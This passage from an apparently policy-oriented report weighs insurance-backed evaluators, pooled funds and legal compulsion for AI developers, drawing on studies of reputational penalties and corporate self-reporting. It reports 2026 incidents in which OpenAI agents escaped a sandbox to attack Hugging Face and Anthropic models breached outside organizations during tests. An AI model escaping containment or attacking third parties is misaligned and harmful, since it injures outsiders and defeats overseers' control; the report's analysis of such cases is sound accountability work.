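Weil proposes instead that evaluators answer to somebody who loses money when the evaluators are wrong. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down buildings.

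Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. Before overheads and profit, an insurer should charge $20 million a year. An insurer that trusted a lax evaluator and put the risk at 1% would charge $10 million and could expect to lose $10 million a year on average. Insurers therefore have good reason to hire rigorous evaluators, make coverage depend on repairs, and reassess the risk when the developer begins a major training run. A secretive developer would pay more because the insurer would have to allow for what it couldn't see. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge any models.

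This works much less well for the largest risks. Suppose the same developer also has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but if the policy pays out at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $10 million a year. The insurer bears only 1% of the risk, so it has little reason to investigate the rest.

Weil accepts this. He would keep public oversight of extreme risks, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones. He also suggests that all developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. He argues that precautions against small and enormous accidents overlap, since tighter containment prevents both. This argument is persuasive for escapes like the one in July, but less so for biological weapons, where a developer could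 have very few ordinary claims and still pose a grave danger.

Insurers also pay only for harm that someone can trace to the developer. Hugging Face could not at first say whose agents had attacked it, and a less capable victim might never have found out.

### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at 10 to 50 million dollars per company. An independent non-profit would choose the evaluators, pay them and rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long. Evaluators could then report unfavourable findings without losing the developer as a paying client. By contrast, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. The idea has some support from a trial in Gujarat, India,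 where factory auditors reported more truthfully after reforms that included payment from a central pool.

The main weakness is that neither the fund nor the evaluator suffers the consequences of a missed danger, so an honest evaluator with poor methods could keep getting work for years. If the scheme were voluntary, a developer could also stop paying or refuse access after a critical report. A law could compel payment and access, but the fund would still need a way to identify competent evaluators.

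A government could combine the proposals. Insurers would have the strongest incentive to check for common harms they can afford to cover, and a fund could pay for tests of dangers too large to insure.

### The case against compulsion

Opponents worry that lawmakers will choose the wrong tests and then be unable to get rid of them. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions in a sample. Officials can easily enforce this rule, but a developer could train a model to pass, and that model might still break out of a sandbox during a hacking test. An agency may have to consult everyone who has built a business around a bad test before dropping it, whereas a voluntary evaluator can drop it within a week.

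Setting outcomes instead of tests reduces this problem, but it increases the need for officials who can judge whether a developer has achieved those outcomes. An agency without such officials could be worse than no agency, because its approval would reassure the public about systems that nobody had properly checked.

Compulsion may also make firms less candid. Braithwaite found that inspectors who arrived with a tough manner learned little, and a nursing home administrator told him it was demoralizing to deal with inspectors who always assumed the worst. California sued OpenAI about three months after the company published its account of the July attack, which included the alerts its staff had missed. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise the company to disclose less about its own incidents.

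Supporters of legal force can reply that the law can require reports and punish concealment. This works for facts an inspector knows to ask about, but less well for an engineer's vague sense that something is wrong, which is often what the inspector most needs to hear. Engineers would share such concerns more readily with a regulator that mostly persuades than with one that mostly prosecutes, so Ayres and Braithwaite's approach partly answers the objection.

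### What would count as evidence

People who want evaluation backed by law should be able to find developers that face similar publicity but different legal duties. If the developers that answer to inspectors repair expensive faults sooner, that would be strong evidence that legal force helps. If those bound only by the Accord repair them just as quickly, the law is adding little.

Opponents who expect firms to become secretive can look at reports of near misses, in which something went wrong without doing serious harm. If these reports stop after a law takes effect but serious accidents continue at the same rate, firms are probably hiding near misses. If firms keep reporting near misses and serious accidents become rarer, the opponents should concede that compulsion has not made firms secretive. They would also want to see regulators abandon a test soon after researchers show it is flawed.

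Researchers could compare the three proposals by planting known faults in a developer's systems and sending in evaluators hired by the developer, by an insurer and by a fund. Weil would expect the insurer's evaluators to find more of the insurable faults than the developer's. Koivula and Tlaie would expect the fund's evaluators to be more willing to report what they found. If the verifiers that found the most faults then lost the most clients, that would be strong evidence against Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

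## Do firms pay for harming people who are not their customers?

Older industries already provide some evidence on what changes firms' conduct. People who rely on reputation and people who want legal force disagree first about what happens when a firm harms someone who is not its customer. A family whose well a factory has poisoned may buy nothing from the factory, so the factory's owner loses trust only if other people react. Economists have looked for signs of such a reaction in share prices.

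### Measuring a lost reputation

A firm's share price reflects what investors expect the firm to earn. If news of misconduct makes them expect a fine, the firm's market value should fall by roughly the amount of the fine. It should fall further if they also expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more. An event study measures the total fall around the news, and subtracting the fine and other legal costs leaves an estimate of the reputational loss.

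Suppose a regulator announces that a firm worth $10 billion misled its customers. The regulator fines the firm $50 million and orders it to pay those customers $30 million in compensation.

1. In the three days around the announcement, the stock market rises by 1%. The firm's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, so they should have risen by 1.2%.
2. They fall by 2.8% instead. The abnormal return, the part that the market's movement doesn't explain, is −2.8% − 1.2% = −4%.
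3. A 4% fall costs the shareholders 400 million dollars.
4. The fine and the compensation explain 80 million of that. The other 320 million is the estimated reputational loss.

In general,

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

reputational loss = abnormal fall in value − fines − compensation

where β measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their usual return on a day when the market doesn't move (zero in the example). Researchers estimate both from the months before the news.

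A single case is weak evidence because share prices also move for no obvious reason. If these movements are typically about 2% over three days, the average across 100 unrelated cases will be off by only about 0.2%.

Any loss the researcher forgets to subtract gets counted as reputational loss, and averaging doesn't fix this. For example, investors may fear stricter rules or expect the firm to give up a profitable practice. *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* (2001) notes that many event studies had found unexpectedly large losses and attributed them to reputation or goodwill. It set out to test that explanation.

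### When a firm deceives its investors

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 cases that US federal authorities brought from 1978 to 2002 over false accounts. A case could run for years, from the first suspicious announcement to the last lawsuit, so they added up the abnormal returns on every day with relevant news. The 384 firms with enough data lost 38% of their value on average.

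To estimate the reputational loss of a firm that falsified its accounts, researchers must also subtract the amount by which the false figures inflated its market value. Suppose investors value a firm at 1.5 times its recorded assets, and its managers report assets of 110 million dollars when the true figure is 100 million. Investors will value the firm at 165 million dollars instead of 150 million. When investors learn the true figure, the extra 15 million disappears even if nobody trusts the firm any less.

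Corrections of this kind explained about a quarter of the total loss, and fines and investors' lawsuits about 9%. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining two-thirds, just over $100 billion across the 384 firms, to lost reputation. That is about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

The estimate includes the cost of new financial controls and the time managers spent dealing with investigators, so some of that money probably doesn't reflect lost trust. Half of the firms also went out of business or left the stock exchange while their cases were open, and some may have been failing anyway. But among the 194 firms that survived, the reputational share was higher, at 73%, so failing firms don't explain the result.

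The study also found little sign that markets reward honesty. When a firm itself disclosed an accounting irregularity, its shares fell by an average of 25.5% in a day, about the same as the 25.2% average for all first signs of trouble, including auditor departures and whistleblower reports. The inequality for truthful reporting includes only the reputational loss beyond what an honest admission would have caused, which may be much smaller than the total. However, these firms had already misled people and confessed late, so their losses are little evidence of what happens to a firm that reports a problem promptly.

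### When the victims are strangers

Pollution usually hurts people who don't trade with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms lost market value when news of a violation broke, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. They concluded that most of the punishment comes from legal penalties rather than damage to the firm's reputation.

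*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, from the asset manager Mirova, summarizes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. For the 148 violations with known penalties, the penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's value but shares fell by only 0.62%, leaving no loss to attribute to reputation. When the researchers excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, penalties left about a fifth of the fall unexplained, but this remainder was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Larger fines were associated with larger losses, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

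Attitudes to pollution have changed since 2000, so the result might have been out of date. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original findings and then repeated the study with newer cases. Share prices fell by less than before, and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average. (Wehrly worked on both studies, so this is a less independent check than it could be.)

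Polluters and firms with false accounts differ in many ways besides the identity of their victims. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, made a closer comparison by studying British firms punished for breaking financial rules between 2001 and 2011. Regulators then normally said nothing until an investigation ended, when they announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Private lawsuits seldom followed. Investors therefore learned almost everything on one day and didn't have to guess the size of the fine.

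The researchers began with 83 announcements about listed companies and kept 40, after removing those where news had leaked, the compensation was unclear or something else had happened to the company at about the same time. In 26 cases the firm had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for example through weak checks on money laundering.

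| Average, as a share of the firm's market value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None detected |

Regulators imposed larger fines, relative to the firms' value, for harm to third parties, yet investors barely reacted to those cases. Armour and colleagues also checked whether the losses in cases without third-party harm simply reflected profits that the firms would no longer earn once they stopped the misconduct. Losses were no larger where the misconduct had clearly been profitable, which makes that explanation less likely.

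With only fourteen cases, the British study's estimate for third parties is so imprecise that a true reputational loss of 1.5% would be compatible with it. Half of these cases were failures to report transactions properly, which is very different from poisoning a river or breaking into a company's computers. On its own, the study would be weak evidence that harming third parties doesn't damage a firm's reputation, but it agrees with the much larger American study of pollution.

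Customers' self-interest probably explains the pattern. Customers who learn that a bank sold unsuitable products to others have reason to fear that it will do the same to them, but their savings are no less safe if the bank failed to notice a stranger laundering money.

The law may therefore have to provide nearly all the deterrence against harming outsiders. In the earlier example, a false safety claim gained a firm 100 million dollars, the fine was 1 million and the reputational loss was 500 million. Without the reputational loss, the lie would be profitable even if the firm were certain to be caught. With a one-in-four chance of exposure, the fine would have to exceed 400 million to deter the lie. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo similarly concluded that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

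### What a stranger's injury tells a customer

The attack on Hugging Face falls between the table's two columns. OpenAI's customers were not the victims, but many of them use its models as agents with access to their own code and data. An agent that left its sandbox and stole another company's credentials could plausibly misbehave on a customer's network too, so a customer might leave OpenAI out of self-interest alone.

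Other AI harms would give customers much less reason to leave. If a terrorist used a chatbot to plan an attack, that would not show an accountant that the chatbot was any worse at spreadsheets. The argument that reputation restrains firms is reasonable when an accident reveals a fault that could also hurt customers. It is weakest for misuse by third parties, which includes some of the gravest dangers.

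### Shaming employers in front of their workers

Share prices show what investors expect a firm to lose, but not whether other firms behave better as a result, which a study of workplace safety tested directly.

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about serious violations. It sent them to local media and trade publications when the fine was at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. David Michaels, who ran the agency, hoped the releases would deter other companies in the same industry and area, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

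The threshold created a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably not done anything much worse than one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If nearby workplaces improve more after the larger fine, publicity is the likely cause. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff and found that other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries after a press release. JLC's *Study*, a trade-press account, reports a 73% improvement in compliance. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release did.

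These releases seem to have reduced the harm itself, whereas the effect of the Los Angeles hygiene grades on illness is disputed. The study is therefore some of the best evidence that bad publicity can make firms safer, including firms that nobody has yet accused of anything.

But employers seem to have been responding to workers rather than to customers or the general public. Johnson finds evidence that they improved safety to avoid costly responses from their staff, who might demand more pay or organize if they thought the job was dangerous. The American Economic Association, which published the study, suggests that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

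Workers count as trading partners here because they sell their labor to the firm, and they can penalize it when they are hurt. The study therefore fits the pattern in the share prices, but it doesn't show that publicity would protect people who don't trade with the firm, such as a family living downstream.

The publicity also depended on law enforcement, because an OSHA inspector had to enter the workplace before there was anything to announce. Managers who read about a neighbor's fine may also have worried that an inspector would visit them next. The cutoff separates the effect of the announcement from the effect of the fine, but an announcement can remind people of the regulator as well as shame the offender.

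### When customers blame the whole industry

The discovery that Volkswagen had rigged its diesel cars to pass emissions tests hurt carmakers that were not involved in the cheating. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) studied the effect on the other German carmakers in the United States. They compared how manufacturers' sales changed after the scandal, and used a model of demand to estimate how much less buyers would pay for a German car.

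Buyers valued the other German makers' vehicles at $2,057 less on average, and the spillover cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. Internet searches and the mood of Twitter posts supported the view that German engineering as a whole had lost standing. An earlier version of the paper, by Bachmann and colleagues, names the affected brands as BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. It separates the loss of reputation from a general move away from diesel, which worsened the drop in sales, and from the sales these brands gained from buyers who avoided Volkswagen.

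BMW suffered the loss even though its car had mostly stayed within the legal limit in the road test that exposed Volkswagen. Customers can evidently punish a group of firms without checking which of them did wrong, so behaving well only partly protects a firm.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal does not clearly show that customers punish firms for harming outsiders. The extra fumes damaged the lungs of people who had never bought a Volkswagen, but the company had also lied to its own customers about what they were buying. People shopping for a German car could have been worried about the lie without caring about the harm to others.

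### OpenAI after July, Anthropic after February

Nobody can run an ordinary event study on the July attack, because OpenAI was a private company with no daily share price. Outsiders have only figures that become available irregularly and reflect many causes at once.

The valuations that Basu reported at the end of September 2026 show no sign of a collapse in trust, although OpenAI had admitted to the attack ten weeks earlier and in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion was what it hoped investors would accept, and Anthropic's $2 trillion came from a leaked document in which the company described its own prospects, so neither is a public market price. Press reports of a private company's revenue and user numbers deserve similar caution, since they often rely on unnamed sources.

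Even if the growth figures were accurate, damage to reputation could still have reduced revenue. Suppose a developer is on course to double its revenue from $10 billion to $20 billion, but an incident drives away a tenth of the business it would have had, and it ends the year with $18 billion. Newspapers report 80% growth, a figure that doesn't show the $2 billion lost through damage to its reputation. Measuring that loss would require knowing what the developer would have earned without the incident, which nobody observes.

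A better model released in the same months could hide the loss as well. Long contracts could also hide it, because a business customer that decided in July to leave might have to wait until the following year. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't solve the problem if AI developers share a reputation, as German carmakers do, because customers who lost trust in all of them would buy less from each, and their market shares could stay the same.

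Growth rules out a loss of trust large enough to outweigh everything else that was going well, but it could hide a smaller one. A company can more easily ignore a loss that nobody can see in its accounts, which matters if a manager is tempted to cut corners. But a careful manager who can see the sales records might know that the July attack had been expensive.

Anthropic's case is different because it changed its policy publicly, rather than being caught in a lie, and the change did not in itself injure anyone. Some customers may even have welcomed it, since a developer that doesn't pause will keep supplying them with better models. Anthropic's later growth suggests that customers don't insist on a costly promise of restraint that mostly benefits other people. But that growth is very little evidence of how they would react if they discovered that Anthropic had faked a safety test.

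### Staff who object on other people's behalf

If workers were the audience that made OSHA's press releases effective, AI developers' own staff may be best placed to punish these firms. Staff objections in 2026 went beyond self-interest. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, was worried about the dangers of AI, not his own working conditions. Staff have also pressed for more caution in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

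This is the most promising evidence that harming outsiders can have consequences for an AI developer, because the developer can't easily replace the people who are objecting. In the month Coxon resigned, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Staff pressure may have contributed. But the July attack was still in the news and OpenAI was under legal scrutiny, so we can't tell from the timing which pressure mattered most.

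Resigning also sends a stronger signal than signing a letter, because it means giving up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. If many people sign and nobody leaves, a developer may reasonably conclude that it can carry on as before. But resignations often remove the people who would have objected to the next bad decision.

### The data that would settle it

Developers already hold much of the information that could answer the question. An evaluator or regulator with access to it could look at four things:

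- **Renewals.** Did OpenAI's business customers cancel or shrink their contracts more often after July 21 than before, and did those who use agents react more strongly than those who only use a chatbot? A stronger reaction among the former would suggest that customers were protecting themselves.
- **Discounts.** A developer can keep a nervous customer by charging less, so stable sales could conceal a loss of trust that prices would reveal.
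- **Hiring.** The share of researchers who turn down job offers, the pay needed to attract them and the rate at which staff leave would show whether employees punish harm to outsiders. Exit interviews would help to separate objections to a company's conduct from better offers elsewhere.
- **Spending across the industry.** If customers trusted all developers less, they might delay AI projects altogether. Comparing similar firms that had and had not planned to use AI agents before July could detect this.

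Once a large developer's shares trade publicly, researchers could also run event studies on its later incidents. They would need many incidents, including some that reveal a danger to customers and some that harm only non-customers. If the developer's market value fell by much more than the expected penalties in both groups, that would be strong evidence that reputation can protect the public. If it fell that much only when customers were in danger, AI developers would resemble the polluters and the British banks, and non-customers would have to rely on the law for protection.

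## When a firm's report about itself can be believed

The developers hold nearly all of that data and most of the facts about their own accidents. But firms and individuals sometimes report things that damage them. Factories tell regulators about illegal spills, and drivers call the police after a collision. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, suggest that people own up because they fear harsher treatment if they don't. They model how lenient a regulator has to be to make confessing worthwhile.

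### What a confession can cost

Suppose a regulator fines firms 10 million dollars for a violation and has a 20% chance of discovering it. A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay 2 million on average. If the regulator offers a reduced fine of up to 2 million to firms that come forward, confessing costs no more than silence. In general, a firm reports when

reduced fine ≤ chance of detection × full fine

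A reduced fine of 2 million for firms that confess doesn't make breaking the rule more attractive, because a firm expects to pay 2 million whether it confesses or not. If the regulator cut that fine to 1 million, firms would still confess, but more of them would break the rule.

Confessions also save the regulator work. A regulator that inspects one in five of 1,000 firms would have to inspect 200. If 100 of the firms have broken the rule and all of them confess, it would inspect one in five of the other 900, or 180. Those 900 are all innocent, but the regulator can't stop inspecting them, because guilty firms would then have no reason to confess.

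A confession saves the authorities more effort when they already know about the harm and are looking for the culprit, because it ends the search. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when it had evidence of an attack but did not know who was responsible. If OpenAI had known enough to come forward, it could have spared Hugging Face a good deal of forensic work. Kaplow and Shavell add that the penalty reduction for confessing should shrink as evidence accumulates, because a suspect who expects to be found anyway needs less persuading.

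Their model includes only legal penalties. To add reputation, suppose that reporting the violation costs the firm 3 million dollars in lost trust, and that it loses 8 million if somebody else exposes it. Silence now costs 0.2 × (10 + 8) = 3.6 million on average. Reporting costs 3 million plus the reduced fine, so the regulator has to cut the fine to 0.6 million. This is the condition for honest reporting from the start of the report, with the cost of an honest admission written out separately:

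reduced fine ≤ chance of detection × (full fine + reputational loss if exposed) − reputational loss from reporting

| Chance of detection | Expected cost of silence (millions) | Largest reduced fine that still brings a confession (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | None is low enough |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 6.0 |

If the chance of detection is below about 17%, this firm stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. The regulator could inspect more often or punish concealment as a separate offense. Under American law, for example, a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances risks fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release. With a 10% chance of detection, an extra penalty of 20 million for concealment would raise the expected cost of silence from 1.8 to 3.8 million, and the firm would then report its violation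 if the fine for a reported violation were no more than 0.8 million.

If journalists and customers treat a firm that confesses as harshly as one that somebody else exposes, both reputational losses are 8 million and no discount is enough at a 20% chance of detection. In the accounting cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, shares fell about as far when a firm disclosed an irregularity itself as when the news came from elsewhere, which suggests that this can happen.

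Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people in practice still don't report. The discount may be too small. Some people misjudge the risk or don't realize that they have broken a rule; a factory owner may not know that a chemical the factory uses is regulated. Others know from their own circumstances that nobody is likely to find out.

That last reason skews which violations regulators hear about. Suppose the regulator offers a reduced fine of 2 million dollars for confessing, based on an average detection rate of 20%, and leave reputation aside. A firm that puts its own risk at 40% would rather pay 2 million than an expected 4 million. A firm that puts its risk at 5% expects silence to cost only half a million, so it says nothing. Most confessions therefore come from firms that had good reason to expect discovery, and the regulator doesn't learn about the best-hidden violations.

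### What companies confessed to the EPA

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began offering a bargain of this kind. Its fines have two parts. One takes back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, for example by not buying a filter. The other, the "gravity" part, is punishment. The agency would waive the gravity part for a company that found a violation through systematic checks on itself, disclosed it within 21 days without prompting, corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent a repeat. A company that found the violation some other way could have the gravity part cut by 75%.

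The agency presented the policy as a success because, by October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared about 3,400 self-reported violations, from 137 cases between 1994 and 1999, with violations that the agency had found through its standard enforcement.

| | Disclosed under the policy | Found through standard enforcement |
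|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including illegal emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount for disclosure | $5,674 | $17,800 in cases the agency handled itself; $527,236 in court cases |

One of the agency's newsletters highlighted 600 violations by the telephone company GTE. Of these, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites, and the other 89 were missing plans for dealing with diesel spills.

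Pfaff and Sanchirico consider several explanations for why companies confessed to so little, including that some may have reported trivial violations to distract the agency from serious ones. The most convincing explanation is that the agency forgave only the gravity part of the fine, so a company that expected a 20% chance of detection would gain by confessing only if that part was more than 80% of the fine. GTE's case easily met this test, since the agency waived $2.38 million and left the company with $52,264 to pay, about 2% of the total.

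Now take a factory that saved so much money by not replacing its filters that those savings would make up half of its fine. Confessing would cost it half the fine for certain, whereas silence would cost it a fifth of the fine on average, so it keeps quiet. Pfaff and Sanchirico lacked the data to test this explanation properly, but they knew how the fine was divided in seven other disclosed cases. In five of them, the company's gain made up 2% or less of the fine.

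There are also more ordinary explanations. The policy excluded violations that had caused serious harm or might do so. Missing paperwork may also be cheaper to find than a leak. A company that admitted to illegal emissions could face a private lawsuit over the damage, which was seldom a risk with a corrected paperwork failure.

The companies may have been finding and fixing serious problems without reporting them. A company could have repaired a leak and told nobody, which would have been good for the people living nearby but would not have appeared in the data. The study is still a strong reason not to judge a firm's candor by how many problems it admits, and the severity of the worst one is a better guide.

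### Whether a confession is a sign of a careful firm

A company that bothers to report a minor violation may also be careful about its emissions. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short tested this idea in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), which followed facilities that had voluntarily disclosed violations and promised to police themselves. These facilities later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections away from them, and the results suggest that this was justified.

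Companies chose whether to disclose, so the improvement may have come from the kind of manager who discloses rather than from the disclosure. This matters for designing a policy, but much less for deciding which firms to believe, because disclosure can be a reliable sign of improvement without causing it.

However, disclosing minor violations is a sign of a careful firm only while careless firms don't do the same. If disclosure brings fewer inspections, a firm hiding a serious violation has a strong reason to disclose minor ones. Regulators who reward disclosure therefore need to keep inspecting some of the firms that disclose.

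*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), an earlier study by the same two researchers, examined which American industrial facilities followed through on commitments to police themselves. It covered facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to do so.

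Threats didn't help, perhaps because a company that makes a promise under threat of a penalty only wants to avoid the penalty. Surveillance did help, because it makes a company more likely to keep its promise afterwards. This is discouraging in the case of AI developers, who have made many of their promises just after an embarrassing incident or under government pressure, and whom no regulator monitors as closely as the EPA monitors a large smokestack.

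### More candor or more accidents

Suppose a firm reported 10 incidents last year and 15 this year. A newspaper would probably conclude that it had become more dangerous. But the number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and on what share of them the firm reports, so the same 15 reports could have very different causes:

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20 | 50% | 10 |
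| This year, if the firm is more candid | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| This year, if it has more accidents | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| This year, if it is both safer and more candid | 18 | 83% | 15 |

French nuclear power offers a rare chance to separate these possibilities. Plant managers must report "significant safety events", which are mostly small departures from the rules for running a reactor, to the national safety authority. A manager whose pay depends on the plant's safety record has a reason to overlook some of them. Since 2006, the law has also required each département (a local administrative area) with a nuclear plant to fund a commission that monitors it. These commissions, made up of local politicians, environmentalists, union members and experts, question the managers at least twice a year, and some hire their own specialists. They can tell the public what they learn, though they can't impose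 fines.

Some commissions had about 5,000 euros a year to spend and others had more than 190,000. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) used these differences to study how monitoring affected the managers. The data covered 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015, and the main analysis used 234 yearly observations.

The study used events that a manager can't hide to test whether a change in reports reflected candor or safety. When a reactor shuts down automatically, it stops producing electricity, so the authority is bound to notice. The unplanned use of an emergency safeguard system is also hard to conceal. If better-funded monitoring led to more reports because the plants had become more dangerous, these events should have become more common too.

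Reactors whose commissions had less than 50,000 euros reported an average of 13.5 events a year, while those whose commissions had more than 100,000 euros reported 10.6. This difference doesn't establish that monitoring reduced reporting, because a commission that suspects its plant of hiding things may ask for a larger budget. The researchers therefore used changes in funding that had nothing to do with the plants. These changes came from mistakes that départements made in forecasting their own revenue, which affected how much money they later had for the commissions.

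On this basis, an extra 2,000 euros for a commission led to about 1% more reported events. Neither automatic shutdowns nor the electricity lost to breakdowns and unplanned maintenance changed significantly, and the use of safeguard systems fell slightly. Bizet and colleagues conclude that managers had become more willing to report and that the plants had not become more dangerous.

The estimate is fragile. When the researchers compared each reactor only with itself over time, the effect was significant only at the 10% level, and it was not significant even at that level when they used the logarithm of the number of reports. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a later version by the same three economists, uses records going back to 1978 and reaches much the same conclusion, that monitoring made managers comply better with their duty to report but had little or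 no direct effect on safety.

That second finding suggests that candor does not produce safety by itself. Work on American reactors suggests that a regulator may have more effect. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and that their employees had less emergency training, even though the regulator also keeps inspectors at the plants. If distance had only made managers more secretive, the distant plants should have recorded fewer incidents. A plausible reason for the contrast is that the American regulator can order a plant to change, while a French commission can only ask questions and publish the answers.

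Ranking AI developers by the number of incidents they report is likely to reward those that disclose less. A better method, used in the French study, is to compare voluntary reports with events a developer can't hide, such as an attack on a company that keeps its own logs. If a developer's voluntary reports fall while victims keep appearing, it has probably become less candid.

### Five conditions for belief

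The model and the field studies suggest five conditions to check before relying on what a firm reports about itself:

1. The firm knows the facts. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas facilities. A company that skipped this work could say quite sincerely that it knew of no leaks.
2. Somebody has defined what the firm should report. French managers work from written criteria. Without them, a firm can call an embarrassing event a technical glitch and leave it out.
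3. Someone outside the firm can check. This could be an inspector, an evaluator or a victim with records of its own.
4. Honesty costs the firm less than the risk of exposure. Leniency for firms that confess and penalties for those that conceal both help.
5. Staff can speak without being punished for it. The people who see a problem first are often the ones whose pay or careers will suffer if they report it.

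The conditions can work against each other. A company that investigates itself thoroughly creates documents that a court can demand and gives more employees something to leak. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe how some American companies discovered unexpected emissions in the early 1990s, reported them to regulators and received large fines. Other firms could reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to investigate.

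A report can also meet the conditions on one point and fail them on another. A bank's customers can check what it tells them about their own balances, but not what it tells them about its loans. Judging each statement separately makes more sense than deciding whether a firm is trustworthy in general.

### Anthropic's three breaches

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations that it had configured wrongly, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used internally. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

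People rarely invent facts that damage them, so an admission against interest deserves more belief than a boast. Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by exaggerating the number of organizations its models had attacked, so its disclosure is good evidence of at least three breaches. Anthropic also deserves some credit for including the internal model, because outsiders are unlikely to ask about a model they have never used.

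The victims could help verify that there were at least three incidents, but not that there were only three, a claim that favors Anthropic. Each victim could contradict the company about its own case, but none was in a position to know whether there were others. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

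The number of breaches a company misses depends on how well it searches. If a review has a 60% chance of finding any given breach and it finds three, the best guess is that there were five. Anthropic could estimate the detection rate of its own reviews by planting traces of simulated break-ins in its records and counting how many its reviewers found. A disclosure that included this rate would be much more informative than one that only listed the breaches.

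Anthropic's admission, like OpenAI's announcement of July 21, is weaker evidence of character because the firm risked being exposed anyway. Journalists and officials now had good reason to ask whether other developers' agents had also escaped. Confessing had probably also become less damaging, because a second developer with the same problem is less shocking than the first. The dates alone don't show how much of the time since April Anthropic spent unaware of the breaches and how much it spent deciding what to say.

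### A late warning to Australia

In another case, OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The delay makes the company's silence about other incidents less reassuring, though it is no reason to think that what OpenAI eventually told the Australians was false.

The remedy depends on when OpenAI understood what had happened. If it found out late, it failed the first condition and needs better monitoring and a quicker route from the engineers who notice something odd to the managers who can act on it. If it knew and waited, it failed the fourth condition, because it must have thought disclosure would hurt it more than waiting, and the remedy is a heavier penalty for delay.

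A firm that intends to confess eventually may still be tempted to wait, since the problem might turn out to be smaller than it looked, or nobody else might notice. The EPA dealt with this by giving its discount only to companies that disclosed a violation within 21 days of discovering it and before anyone had prompted them. Laws on incident reporting can set a similar deadline. A deadline also defines what counts as late, and without one a developer can always say that it was still investigating.

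Early warning is also valuable in itself. Kaplow and Shavell note that a prompt report of a toxic spill can make the damage easier to limit. A government that learns of a problem with its computer systems weeks later may still punish somebody, but it has lost the chance to change passwords or warn the people whose records were at risk.

### Developers that grade their own progress

Some self-reports give measurements rather than admit faults. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how far AI had automated their own research. Such automation could speed up the development of more dangerous models.

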